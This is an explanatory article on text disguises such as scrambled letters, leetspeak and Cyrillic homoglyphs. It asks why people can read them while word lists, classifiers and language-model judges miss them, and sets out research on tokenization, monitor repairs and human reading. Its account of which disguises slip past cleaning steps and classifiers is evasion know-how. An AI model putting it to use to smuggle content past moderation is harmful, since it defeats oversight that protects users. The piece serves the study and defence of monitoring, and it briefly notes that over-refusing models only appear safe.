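# Text that people can read and machine monitors misread

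## How a person and a program take in the same text

Disguised text is text that someone has altered so that an unaided person can still read it but a program may not. People have long made such alterations, often for fun. Gamers spell nicknames with digits, and chain emails jumble the middle letters of words. The alterations matter for safety because automated systems now screen much of what people post, send and ask chatbots to write. Any such system is a monitor, whether it is a list of banned words or a large language model, a program that has been trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions about a passage. A harmful message gets through if its recipient can read it and the monitor can't.

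This can happen because a person starts from the shapes of the letters, while most programs start from numbers and never use the shapes. The harmless word *doctor* can illustrate both processes.

### From stored numbers to the eye

A computer stores each character of a text as a number. Nearly all modern software takes these numbers from Unicode, a standard that covers the world's writing systems. Each number is called a code point and is written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. The code points for *doctor* are U+0064, U+006F, U+0063, U+0074, U+006F, and U+0072.

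Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, according to *General Structure*, the Unicode Consortium's chapter on the design of the standard. The most important principle here is that Unicode encodes characters, not glyphs. A character is an abstract unit of writing, while a glyph is a shape on a screen or page, designed by the font maker. Plain text holds, in the chapter's words, "enough information to permit the text to be rendered legibly, and nothing more".

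The font supplies the shape of each character. Common font formats such as TrueType and OpenType contain a table called "cmap", which, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions*, holds the default glyph for each character; other tables can substitute a different glyph depending on context. Software looks up U+0064, finds the outline of a *d*, and paints it. The reader sees only the painted shape and can't tell from it that the stored character was U+0064.

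The linguist Karen Stollznow explains in *Sramcbled wrods* that skilled readers draw on familiar letter patterns, a word's overall shape and the sentence around it, mostly without reading letter by letter. They predict what is coming and check the prediction against the page. This is why people overlook their own typos and can still read a damaged word.

The Latin small *a* is U+0061, or 97 in decimal. The Cyrillic small *а*, used in Russian, is U+0430, or 1072. Most fonts draw the two identically, so *cat* typed with the Cyrillic letter still looks like *cat*. But a plain search of the page for *cat* will skip it, because the search only tests whether the numbers are equal, and 1072 fails to match 97 just as the number for *q* would.

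The Unicode Consortium deliberately gives letters from different scripts separate codes even where they look the same; its own example is the Latin *o*, the Cyrillic *o* and the Greek omicron. Within a script it avoids duplicates, so French, German and English share one *Y*. Many older encodings already distinguished the look-alikes, and merging them would also cause problems when changing case. For example, three different capital letters have the shape of a *D* with a bar through it, and each has its own lowercase form. If they shared a code, software would have no way to determine which lowercase letter to produce. The look-alikes are also permanent, because the Consortium has promised never to remove or reassign a character.

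### From the same numbers to tokens

Before a language model processes *doctor* as text, a tokenizer, which is a separate and much simpler program, cuts the string into tokens, or pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a row in a table of numbers it learned during training. The model takes these rows as its input, and no font is involved at any step.

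*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes tokenizers as working mostly as compressors, giving a common word its own token and splitting a rare string into pieces. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, has a single token for *doctor*. If the last two letters are swapped to make *doctro*, it produces *doct* and *ro*, while the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 produces *do*, *ct* and *ro*. A person sees a small slip at the end of a familiar word, but the model receives two or three IDs with different associations instead of the one that went with *doctor* in training. GPT-4's tokenizer splits digits into groups of up to three, so *1337* becomes *133* and *7*.

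*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measures how many tokens change when text is randomly damaged, relative to the length of the original token sequence, for five tokenizers. At a noise level of 0.1, damage to whole words gives a score of about 0.1, while damage to single characters gives 0.66 to 0.86, between six and ten times as much. Part of that difference probably arises because damaging a tenth of all characters at random affects about four in ten five-letter words, while damaging a tenth of all words affects only one in ten. Even so, the scores show that a little tampering with characters can change most of a model's input.

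Tokenizers differ in how much a typo changes their output. ByT5, a model from Google, works on bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, so *doctro* becomes the same six tokens as *doctor* with the last two reversed. However, working on bytes makes sequences much longer. Tokenizers also differ in how they treat a character outside their vocabulary. Many fall back on its bytes, which keeps the information but in an unusual form. Others emit a generic "unknown" token, and the model can't tell what it replaced. Altıntaş and colleagues saw this happen to an ordinary Turkish word for "cow's" in the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model. A model may still work out a misspelled or altered word, since its training data may have included many typos.

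### Three ways to disguise a word

People have found many ways to alter text. Three account for most of the evidence, and *doctor* can illustrate all of them.

| Form | On the screen | Stored code points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | doctor | 0064 006F 0063 0074 006F 0072 |
| Scrambled word | dcotor | 0064 **0063 006F** 0074 006F 0072 |
| Leetspeak | d0ct0r | 0064 **0030** 0063 0074 **0030** 0072 |
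| Homoglyphs | dоctоr | 0064 **043E** 0063 0074 **043E** 0072 |

A scrambled word has its letters in a new order, usually with the first and last kept in place. Reading such words is popularly called typoglycemia, a blend of "typo" and "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar). The name comes from a chain message, itself written in scrambled words, which claimed that research at Cambridge University had shown that only the first and last letters matter. The message was circulating in September 2003, according to Matt Davis, who worked at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge. Nobody at the university had done the research. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) call the claim a hoax and found that scrambled words are generally harder to read. Davis thinks the message contains some truth but is false as a whole.

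Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols of similar shape. It developed in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, the dial-up forerunners of internet forums, where "elite" status gave users access to extra file folders, games and chat rooms. "Leet" is short for "elite" and is often written *1337*. One theory holds that users invented leetspeak to get past word filters that the boards' operators had set up to discourage talk of hacking. It has no fixed alphabet. Mild leetspeak swaps a few vowels for digits, while heavy leetspeak builds letters out of slashes and brackets, and most outsiders cannot read it.

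A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another, or nearly so, but has a different code point, like the Cyrillic *о* in the last row of the table. *Pixel-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026) uses homoglyphs and leetspeak in one sample sentence and points out that the leetspeak characters are plainly digits, whereas the homoglyphs are almost impossible to tell from the letters they replace. A person can therefore see that *d0ct0r* is spelled oddly but may not notice that anything has changed in the Cyrillic version.

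### What a monitor can be

The simplest monitor is a word list. A program compares the code points of the incoming text with those of each banned word and flags any match. If *doctor* is on the list, the program will miss all three disguised versions above, and if it searches inside longer words, it will also flag *doctorate*. People still use lists because they take little computation and anyone can see exactly why a text was flagged.

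A trained classifier instead learns from texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each new text a score, and the system flags any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Since most modern classifiers take tokens as input, disguised text reaches them in the broken form described above.

An operator can use a language model as a judge by giving it the rules in ordinary words, adding the text, and asking for a verdict. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke characters in Chinese posts into their parts or rebuilt them from look-alike symbols, then tested how twelve recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the posts. A judge of this kind is slower and more expensive than a classifier, but it can explain how it interpreted the text.

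A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, so an operator can convert the message to an image before submitting it. The Cyrillic *о* and the Latin *o* then produce much the same pixels, and the model doesn't receive their different code points. Arigala and colleagues built a speech system that searches recordings for a typed keyword, and their results give an idea of how much this can help. The system draws each typed character as an image 16 pixels square and turns the image into a list of numbers. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction, homoglyphs scored 0.785 on average against the Latin letters they imitate, while different Latin letters scored about zero against each other. The comparison system looked characters up in a table that had no entry for the unfamiliar ones. A vision-language model gets this benefit only if it receives the message as an image.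 If it receives a string of characters, it works from tokens like any other language model. Converting the message to an image also adds a chance that the model will misread the picture.

### Reading, recovering, judging

To judge disguised text reliably, any monitor must read the visible form, recover the words the writer intended, and decide whether those words are harmful. Wang and colleagues made these steps observable by asking each model to write down the text as it appeared, the message behind it, a short explanation of its meaning, and a verdict. They then classified each response by the earliest step that went wrong. They counted a transcription as correct if it was at least 85 per cent similar to the reference, and a recovered message as correct if it was at least 70 per cent similar. Different cut-offs would shift some errors from one step to another.

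A model can fail on *d0ct0r* at any of three steps. If it writes down "d0cter", it has misread the form. If it copies *d0ct0r* correctly but treats it as a product code, it has failed to recover the word. If it recovers "doctor" but flags it as a threat, it has misjudged the word, an error it could also make with the plain spelling. A word list combines all three steps into a single comparison. A classifier may not perform these steps at all, and if it does, testers can't observe them. They can only infer recovery by checking whether the classifier's score stays steady between the plain and disguised versions.

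A monitor's final verdict can be wrong in two ways: a false negative passes a harmful text, and a false positive flags a harmless one. Wang and colleagues also reasonably count an unusable answer to a harmful text as a false negative, because the monitor caught nothing, but an unusable answer to a harmless text is not a false positive. A monitor could reduce its false negatives by flagging everything that looks strange. They warn against this because dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography also look strange and are mostly harmless.

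### Measuring the gap

For a given text, the gap is the human recovery rate minus the monitor's recovery rate:

gap = H − M

H is the text's legibility, meaning the share of unaided readers who correctly identify the original words. M is the share of attempts in which the monitor does so. (A monitor that always gives the same answer to the same text has an M of 0 or 1, so testers average over many texts.)

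Suppose 50 people read "The d0ct0r is in" and 48 of them write down the original sentence, so H is 0.96. A language model gets it right in 35 of 50 attempts, so M is 0.70 and the gap is 0.26. Suppose the same model then screens 100 harmful messages disguised in the same way. It recovers 70, correctly flags 80 per cent of those, and passes everything it can't make out. It therefore catches 56 messages and misses 44, of which 30 were messages it couldn't recover and 14 were messages it recovered but didn't flag. If the messages had been spelled plainly, and the model had recovered all 100 and flagged 80 per cent of them, it would still have missed 20. The disguise therefore accounts for 24 of the 44 misses, and blaming it for all 44 would overstate its effect by more than 80 per cent.

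A program can also read some text better than people can. Stollznow notes that computers now unscramble words with remarkable accuracy, and a model could plausibly solve a jumble that most people would give up on.

Text that people can't read either therefore doesn't count. H is close to zero, so the gap can't be much above zero, and in practice the message doesn't get through to its recipient. Such text also makes a poor test, because a model may fail on it when the evidence for the intended reading is no longer there. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese phrase for "narrow-minded" whose characters they split so thoroughly that readers struggle to identify it. For their benchmark, they kept only substitutions from which a person could still tell the source character. To check this, two annotators looked at 572 altered forms without any context, and 99.13 per cent of their 1,144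 answers were exactly right. The annotators saw single characters and knew that they were solving a puzzle, so the result is weaker evidence of how well someone skimming a whole message on a phone would understand it.

Codes that need a tool are a different problem from disguised text, which a person can read unaided. Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, turns a sentence into something that almost nobody can read by eye but any computer can decode instantly. Recipients can read such a message only if they recognise the code and have the software or the key, and a monitor with the same software can decode it just as easily. If the code uses a secret key, the problem becomes one of cryptography.

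## Four views of why monitors miss readable text

Researchers disagree about why monitors miss text that people can read. Some blame the way models process writing, some the size of the model, and some the form in which the text reaches it. Others point out that a monitor can recover a message perfectly and still fail to flag it. Each cause calls for a different repair, so an operator who guesses wrong may pay for a larger model when a table of look-alike letters would have been enough, or build the table when the monitor needed a larger model.

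### The structural view: models don't rebuild words from parts

*Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and vision-language models read differently. People know that writing has parts that combine by rules. A reader separates the marks that belong to different symbols (segmentation), assembles each symbol from its pieces (composition), and connects the result to a letter or word (binding). These abilities let a person read a word with half a letter missing, because only a few completions would make a word.

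On this account, vision-language models rely instead on general visual invariances, which let a model recognise a cat near or far, in sun or in shade, and read *doctor* in hundreds of fonts. These invariances help little when two symbols have merged, because the merged shape isn't an unusual view of either one. A model that hasn't separated the symbols treats the merged shape as a new object and guesses what it is.

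Zhang and colleagues tested this with pictures of Chinese characters spliced together and English words with one half laid over the other. People read them easily, but the models almost never could. People also had no more trouble with the pictures that were hardest for the models than with the rest. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the models rather than the pictures. The argument is fair, but their participants did so well on all the pictures that any difference in difficulty would have been hard to detect.

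They propose fixing this by building knowledge of strokes, letters and character parts into the model. At one point they write that scaling and prompting are not enough to close the gap, but in their conclusion they grant that larger models and more data may help, and say that scaling alone "may be insufficient".

If they are right, a bigger model of the same general design should keep failing on these pictures, while a smaller one with an explicit mechanism for separating symbols should succeed. The view would lose its main support if an ordinary new model read the merged words as well as people do.

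In a later study, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) laid a sharply outlined text over a softly shaded one. Recent models read only the outlined text, even after the researchers told them how to find the shaded one. When the researchers shrank the picture until the outlines vanished, the same models read the shaded text well. The models could evidently recognise the shaded letters but couldn't separate them from the outlines. This fits the claim about segmentation, but it also means that a simple change to the picture can let a model read text it had seemed unable to read.

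Neither team used scrambled words, leetspeak or ordinary homoglyphs. Anyone who applies the structural view to those disguises is extrapolating.

### The capability view: strong models recover the words, cheap monitors don't

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the letters in every word of a sentence, including the first and last, and asked language models to restore it. GPT-4 did so almost perfectly. Weaker models could restore sentences when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but they did worse as the shuffling became heavier. Cao and colleagues call GPT-4's success counter-intuitive because shuffling changes the tokens so much.

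Scrambling the middle letters of English words destroys little information. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, looked for words that become indistinguishable when the order of their middle letters is ignored. Such words, like *form* and *from* or *salt* and *slat*, make up a tiny part of the vocabulary, and the rest of the sentence nearly always shows which one the writer meant. A program that knows enough English can therefore recover the message without seeing any shapes.

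Later work suggests that a model's size matters, but is not the only factor. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every visible one. Larger models coped better than smaller ones in the same family, but families also differed greatly from one another, so training probably matters too. When a model wrote out the clean text, it produced whole words or pieces of words rather than picking out the real letters one at a time. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that the model discounts the noise as it processes the input and has the meaning before it writes anything. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* describes similar robustness on text so thoroughly shuffled that people can hardly read it, so models may even read such text better than people do.

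Cao and colleagues tested no monitors, so extending their findings to monitoring is an inference. The argument is that a platform that screens every message needs something fast and cheap to run, so it uses a small classifier, the kind of model that disguised text defeats. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, fits this pattern. The classifier's remaining failures on a set of hate-speech tests came from surface disguises such as homoglyphs, leetspeak and extra spaces. Zhuo and colleagues also list content moderation among the uses that need models to withstand altered characters.

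If this view is right, larger models in a given family should miss less text under a given disguise, until the strongest miss very little that a person can read. The view is wrong if models' ability to recover the text levels off well below that of people. It would also be in doubt if the pattern held only for scrambled words, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only letter order.

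They also leave open why GPT-4 did so well. Its training data may have included a lot of text with errors, or the ability may appear only at a certain scale. If exposure to errors is enough, an operator can train a small monitor on disguised examples, but if the ability requires scale, the operator has to pay for a large model, at least for the messages that a small one flags as unusual.

### The input view: the monitor receives codes where a person sees shapes

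The token for *0* contains no information about its resemblance to an *o*, though a model may learn from examples that writers swap them. *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the basic fault of tokenisation. A typo that changes most of a word's tokens changes only a few pixels in an image of the word. The paper's system, SeeTok, therefore draws the text as an image and passes it to the part of a vision-language model that processes pictures. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes a variant that draws each word separately, so the model can still generate text in the usual way.

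The argument is strongest for homoglyphs, which barely change how the text looks. It is weaker for scrambled words, but Xing and colleagues think it still applies, because scrambling tends to preserve a word's overall shape. For instance, *dcotor* has its tall letters in the same places as *doctor*, though moving the *t* would change the shape.

Other researchers keep the input as text and clean it. *Baszta* adds a step that turns look-alike characters and digits back into ordinary letters before the text reaches the classifier, with no retraining. For scrambled words, a monitor could use Sperduti and Moreo's method of comparing them, which keeps the first and last letters and puts the middle ones in alphabetical order. *Doctor* and *dcotor* then both become *dcootr*. A list of words with their letters rearranged in the same way would catch either spelling, but it would also confuse *form*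 with *from*.

Drawing and cleaning both rest on the belief that the monitor would do well enough if it received what the reader receives, but they have different weaknesses. Cleaning undoes only the disguises that somebody has anticipated. *Baszta* acknowledges that its developers generated the test disguises themselves, so the results can't show what would happen against a person who adapts to the cleaning.

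Drawing the text as an image needs no such list, but it has other problems. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* that models working from pixels lose less accuracy to typos, but need longer training and a wider range of labelled examples to learn a task. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to do worse on questions when the text is given as an image, although a large, clean rendering can nearly remove the difference.

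To test the input view, a researcher could give one vision-language model the same disguised message as raw characters, as cleaned characters and as a picture. If the view is right, most of the misses caused by the disguise should disappear with the cleaned characters and with the picture, and the picture should help most on homoglyphs and least on heavy scrambles. If the model makes about as many mistakes as before, but different ones, the input was not the main problem.

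### The judgment view: recovering the words is not enough

Wang and colleagues tested models on disguised Chinese posts and concluded that no single step explains the failures. Models made errors in reading, recovery and judgment. Giving a model the post as an image, or warning it that the text might be disguised, could move the error to another step without removing it. On this view, a monitor needs to be good at all three steps, because one that reads better but judges poorly will still let harmful messages through.

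One reason to expect this is that recognizing an insult in a sentence is a different task from deciding whether the writer is making the insult, quoting it or objecting to it. Xing and colleagues found a related problem in their models before giving them extra training. A model could accurately read an instruction in an image and still fail to act on it.

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested models that understood English better than Bangla but reproduced derogatory words about equally often in both. This supports the view only by analogy, because the paper measured what models write rather than what they flag, and Bangla text isn't disguised.

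The view's more modest claim is that some misses happen after the monitor has recovered the original wording. This is almost certainly true, but it also applies to plainly spelled messages. The verdicts of the models that Wang and colleagues tested often differed from the human labels even on unaltered posts, so some apparent misjudgments of disguised text may be ordinary disagreement about what counts as harmful. A model's written account of each step may also not match the process that produced its verdict.

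The bolder claim is that the disguise damages judgment even when the model has recovered every word. Safety training, for example, might work less well on spellings that seldom appear in it. Wang and colleagues don't establish this, but one could test it by comparing a model's verdicts on disguised messages it has restored exactly with its verdicts on the plain originals. If the verdicts match, the bolder claim is wrong, and better recovery would repair all of the disguise's damage.

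### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers tested different things. Zhang and colleagues gave models pictures of merged symbols, while Cao and colleagues gave them strings of intact letters in the wrong order. A model could easily fail at the pictures and succeed with the strings, so both teams could be right about what they measured. Their findings would conflict only if someone used them to predict whether growth alone will let models read whatever people can.

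The capability and input views are compatible for a small classifier, which misreads *d0ct0r* both because its input is bad and because it is too weak to make up for bad input. A stronger model or a cleaning step would then bring the same improvement, and the cheaper one may be the better choice even for someone who thinks large models no longer have the problem.

The structural and input views also overlap, since both start from the observation that people use the shapes of letters. But Zhang and colleagues already gave their models images, and the models still failed, so an image is not always enough. The judgment view is compatible with all the others because it concerns what happens to a message after the stages they describe. Problems at that later stage limit how much any repair based on the other views can achieve.

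### What divides them

All four views assume that people can read damaged text well, and the structural view assumes they can read it very well. Sperduti and Moreo note that scrambled words are harder for people to read. If the disguises that defeat monitors are much harder to read, H is lower than the popular examples suggest, and the gap to explain is smaller.

The capability and input views disagree mainly about whether text models can recover the words from the raw characters. If a strong model could do this for leetspeak and homoglyphs as well as scrambles, it would not need the letters' shapes. If it succeeded only on scrambles, most of the case for the input view would remain, because scrambled text still contains the right letters, whereas a Cyrillic *о* is a different character that only looks like the Latin one.

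If pictures help, that supports the input view, but the kind of picture matters. Reading a clean image of a homoglyph is much easier than reading merged symbols, so good results on clean homoglyph images would not answer Zhang and colleagues.

Cleaning the text is the easiest repair, so the most urgent practical question is whether it is enough. A test has to include disguises that the designers of the cleaning step did not foresee. It also has to include harmless text, because a program that turns digits into letters can corrupt a price or a product code.

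A monitor that recovers the text may still reach the wrong verdict. Testers can easily misjudge this if they look only at harmful messages. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which deals with encoded requests to language models, explains that a model that refuses whatever it can't decode will appear perfectly cautious. Testing it on harmless messages in the same encoding reveals the problem, because it refuses those too. Testers also need to measure recovery on both kinds of message, since a model may treat them differently only because it decoded more of one than of the other.

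## How well people read scrambled words

Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit traced the idea behind the "Cambridge" chain message to Nottingham University, where Graham Rawlinson wrote a PhD thesis on letter order in 1976. Rawlinson recalled in a 1999 letter to *New Scientist* that shuffling the middle letters of words had little or no effect on how well skilled readers understood a text. One fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page. Whoever wrote the message went further, claiming that the middle letters can be "a total mess" without causing any problem.

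Davis illustrated the problem with that claim using BBC News sentences scrambled by the message's rule. One was "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs" (Big council tax increases this year have squeezed the incomes of many pensioners). He found it harder to read than another news sentence in which the letters stayed in the correct half of each word.

The famous message is easy to read partly because of how its writer scrambled it. A later page by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, *The 'Cambridge email'*, lists the reasons. In one sentence, 8 of the 15 words are intact, mostly short grammatical words such as *the* and *and*, which show how the sentence fits together. The altered words tend to keep their sound (*toatl*, not *ttaol*), and many of their letters move only one place (*porbelm*, not *pborlem*). None of them spells another word,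 and the context makes the next word fairly easy to guess. The unit's researchers also scrambled the opening as "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", which follows the same rule but is much harder to read.

Some scrambled sentences can be read in more than one way. Davis reproduces a sentence found by Clive Tooth, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates or that the shapers had points and pleats. Sperduti and Moreo's count suggests that such ambiguity is rare in ordinary English, so it can't be the main reason that scrambled text is harder to read.

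### What scrambling costs a reader

*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) measured how much harder scrambled words are to read than normal ones. The researchers asked 30 students at the University of Durham to read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They had swapped neighbouring letters in every content word of more than four letters, about 40 per cent of all the words. They made the swaps inside the word, at its end or at its beginning, and used normal sentences for comparison.

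| Position of the swap | Example | Words a minute | Fixations per sentence | Share of fixations that went back | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | 10.4 | 15.0% | 236 ms |
| Inside | probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 17.6% | 244 ms |
| End | problme | 189 | 12.6 | 17.5% | 246 ms |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 21.5% | 259 ms |

Swapping letters inside a word cut reading speed by 11 per cent, swapping them at the end by 26 per cent and at the beginning by 36 per cent. Most of the lost time came from extra fixations, the pauses between the eyes' jumps along a line, since each fixation lasted only slightly longer than usual.

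These percentages average over altered and unaltered words, so they understate how much the altered words slowed reading. At 255 words a minute a reader spends about 235 milliseconds on each word, and at 227 words a minute about 264. If the altered words alone caused the delay, each swap inside a word added roughly 70 milliseconds and each swap at the beginning roughly 330. These estimates are crude, because trouble with one word can also slow the reading of the next. Rayner and colleagues suspect that the slowdown would be greater if every word were scrambled. They also made only mild changes, whereas the chain message moves some letters several places, as in *rscheearch*.

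The students answered comprehension questions very accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. A reader can answer a question about a sentence without recovering every word in it, so good comprehension doesn't mean that H, the share of readers who recover the original, was 1. But each student probably read a couple of hundred altered words, so a few failures would be a small percentage and compatible with high legibility.

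In this experiment, it made no difference where in a word the letters were swapped, so *slove* was no easier or harder to read than *probelm*. In related work, though, Rayner and two colleagues found that a swap hinders reading more when it crosses the boundary between two meaningful parts of a word. For example, *susnhine*, which swaps the letters on either side of the boundary between *sun* and *shine*, is harder to read than *sunhsine*, which swaps two letters within *shine*.

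Replacing letters is far worse than moving them. Rayner and colleagues compare their results with a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser, who had put wrong letters into words and measured how much longer people took to read the text:

| Position of the wrong letters | Letters of similar shape | Letters of different shape |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | pncblem, 2 times as long | prkylem, 3 times |
| End | problnc, 2 times | problky, 3 times |
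| Beginning | qroblem, 2.5 times | fyoblem, 4 times |

Comprehension also suffered, unless the wrong letters were inside the word and similar in shape to the right ones. By comparison, the worst swaps in the 2006 experiment made reading take about 1.6 times as long. The two experiments used different readers, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is too large to dismiss. This difference shows that people can't rely on context alone. If they could guess each word from the rest of the sentence, swapping its letters would slow them about as much as replacing them.

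### How psychologists measure the similarity

*Jugde* and *jupte* both differ from *judge* in the third and fourth letters, yet *jugde* seems much more like the real word. This is called the transposed-letter effect, which Perea, Baciero and colleagues (2021), in *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?*, define as the difference in speed and errors between people's responses to the two kinds of string. The comparison separates the effect of swapping two letters from the effect of having the wrong letter in two positions.

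One way to measure how well people read scrambled words is a lexical decision test, in which a person sees a string of letters and presses one key if it is a real word and another if it isn't. The more a false word resembles a real one, the longer people take to reject it and the more often they accept it by mistake. Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, ran this test on 68 French speakers with strings on road signs in a simulated drive. Although the participants were looking for false words, they accepted 11 to 16 per cent of the strings with two letters swapped (the English equivalent would be *gadren* for *garden*). They accepted only 1 to 2 per cent of those with two letters replaced (*gatsen*). They also took 70 to 100 milliseconds longer to reject the swapped strings.

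Masked priming tests what happens before a reader has time to think. The experimenter flashes one string, called the prime, for about 50 milliseconds, hides it behind a mask so that the person doesn't consciously see it, and then shows a real word for a lexical decision. If the prime has already begun to bring the word to mind, the answer comes sooner. People recognise *judge* faster after *jugde* than after *junpe*. The position of the swap matters here too. Davis describes an experiment in which *uhser* helped people recognise *usher* more than *ushre* did. (Researchers have also used masked priming to test leetspeak.)

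A third method tests people during ordinary reading, when they take in some of the next word while still looking at the current one. In *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 100 adults. The upcoming word appeared as *monkey*, *mnokey* or *mrekey*, then changed to *monkey* while the reader's eyes were moving to it. At this early stage, the swapped letters were nearly as useful as the correct spelling. Readers then spent an average of 250 milliseconds on the word after the correct preview, 257 after the one with swapped letters and 290 after the one with wrong letters.

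### Theories of letter position

Older models of reading gave each letter a numbered slot. In McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 interactive activation model, *judge* has J in slot 1, U in slot 2 and so on. *Jugde* matches it in slots 1, 2 and 5, but so does *jupte*. The two are therefore equally similar to *judge* in a slot model, but the transposed-letter effect shows that people process *jugde* as more similar. Slots also make it hard to explain how a reader finds *cat* in *treecat*, where the C has moved from slot 1 to slot 5.

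The overlap model also uses slots, but each letter has a bell curve centred on its true slot, so it also counts, less strongly, in the slots nearby. *Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory* gives the example of the D in *badge*, which is strongest in the third slot and weakest in the first and fifth. If, as a simplification, every curve has a standard deviation of one slot, a letter has about 38 per cent of its weight in its own slot and 24 per cent in each slot next to it. Adding up the weight that each letter has in its correct slot for *judge*, *jugde* scores 85 per cent as much as the correct spelling and *jupte* only 60 per cent. The actual model lets the width of the curve vary with position. A narrower curve for the first letter would explain why moving that letter disrupts reading so much.

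Open-bigram models drop the slots. They represent a word by its ordered pairs of letters, including pairs with other letters in between. *Judge* has ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. *Jugde* has nine of the same pairs, with GD in place of DG. *Jupte* shares only three, JU, JE and UE. The number of shared pairs falls as letters move further. Swapping the U and the G to make *jgdue* leaves seven.

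But *ujdge* also keeps nine of the ten, so a plain count of pairs can't explain why Rayner and colleagues found that a swap at the beginning of a word hinders reading more than one in the middle. Supporters of these models have refined them to account for such results. One version, SERIOL, gives more weight to letters that are close together and allows for crowding, in which neighbouring letters make one another harder to see. Crowding affects the outer letters less because they have a space on one side. Other versions also count pairs made of a letter and the space next to it.

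The Bayesian Reader, a computer model developed by Dennis Norris and colleagues, starts from a more general idea. Norris and Kinoshita (2012), in *Reading through a noisy channel*, argue that readers have no special code for letter order. They represent a word as a plain sequence of letters, as a dictionary does, but their perception of the sequence is noisy, and they work out which word most probably lies behind it. Bayes' rule expresses this as

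P(word | string) ∝ P(string | word) × P(word)

The left side is the probability that a word is the right one, given the string the reader seems to see. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(string | word) is the probability that the word would produce that string. P(word) is the word's probability before the reader sees the string, based on how common the word is and, in a sentence, what came before it.

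Before reading the last word of "Please stay clam", a reader might give *calm* a probability of 0.2 and *clam* 0.0001 (all the numbers here are invented). If the reader sees *calm* as *clam* 5 per cent of the time, and sees a real *clam* correctly 95 per cent of the time, the products are 0.01 for *calm* and 0.000095 for *clam*. *Calm* is therefore about a hundred times more likely, even though the letters spell *clam*. On a seafood menu, *clam* would have the higher prior probability and would be the more likely word. The same rule explains why wrong letters make a word harder to read than moved letters do. Readers easily mistake a letter's position but seldom mistake a G for a P, so when the word is *judge*, P(string | word) is much smaller for *jupte* than for *jugde*.

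In the model, evidence about the letters builds up over a few hundred milliseconds, and the reader stops as soon as one word is probable enough. A reader who has identified the letters but can't yet tell whether they spell *read* or *raed* can settle on *read*, because only *read* is a word. When Norris and colleagues gave the model the Cambridge message, it restored the whole text. The model can also classify *raed* as a non-word, as people can. The unit's researchers say the model explains more of the data than any rival, but acknowledge that not everyone in the field accepts their explanation.

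Psychologists disagree about whether the uncertainty about letter order arises in vision or at a later stage specific to written language. If it arose only in vision, extra visual clues to the order should reduce it. Perea and colleagues tested this by printing strings in which each letter was darker than the one before. Their 36 students found *jugde* much harder to reject as a word than *jupte*, by as much as when all the letters were the same grey. In earlier work, showing the letters one at a time reduced the effect but left a difference of 75 milliseconds. In *Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms*, Massol, Duñabeitia and colleagues (2013) had people judge whether two strings were the same, and the effect was greater for letters than for other symbols. However, the effect nearly disappears in braille, which is read by touch, and this suggests that vision does play a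 part. Perea and colleagues conclude that both stages contribute, which seems the most reasonable reading of the mixed results.

None of these theories depends on the word's overall outline. Research by Dennis Pelli and colleagues, which the Cambridge unit describes, suggests that outlines matter little. The researchers showed people very faint words and could predict how well someone read a word from how well that person identified its separate letters. Word shape may still help in some circumstances, but scrambling mainly preserves a word's set of letters, and Pelli's result weakens the suggestion by Xing and colleagues that scrambled words stay readable because they keep their shape.

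### Missing spaces, age and reading skill

People cope less well with one kind of damage to a text when it also has another. In *Reading without spaces*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) gave French speakers seven-word sentences, some with swapped letters in three words, some with no spaces, and some with both. In one experiment, people read the sentences aloud. With normal spacing, they correctly pronounced 99 per cent of the target words in plain text and 94 per cent of the scrambled ones. Without spaces, the figures fell to 85 and 70 per cent. Reading speed dropped from 157 words a minute in normal text to 133 with scrambled words, 103 with no spaces and 72 with both.

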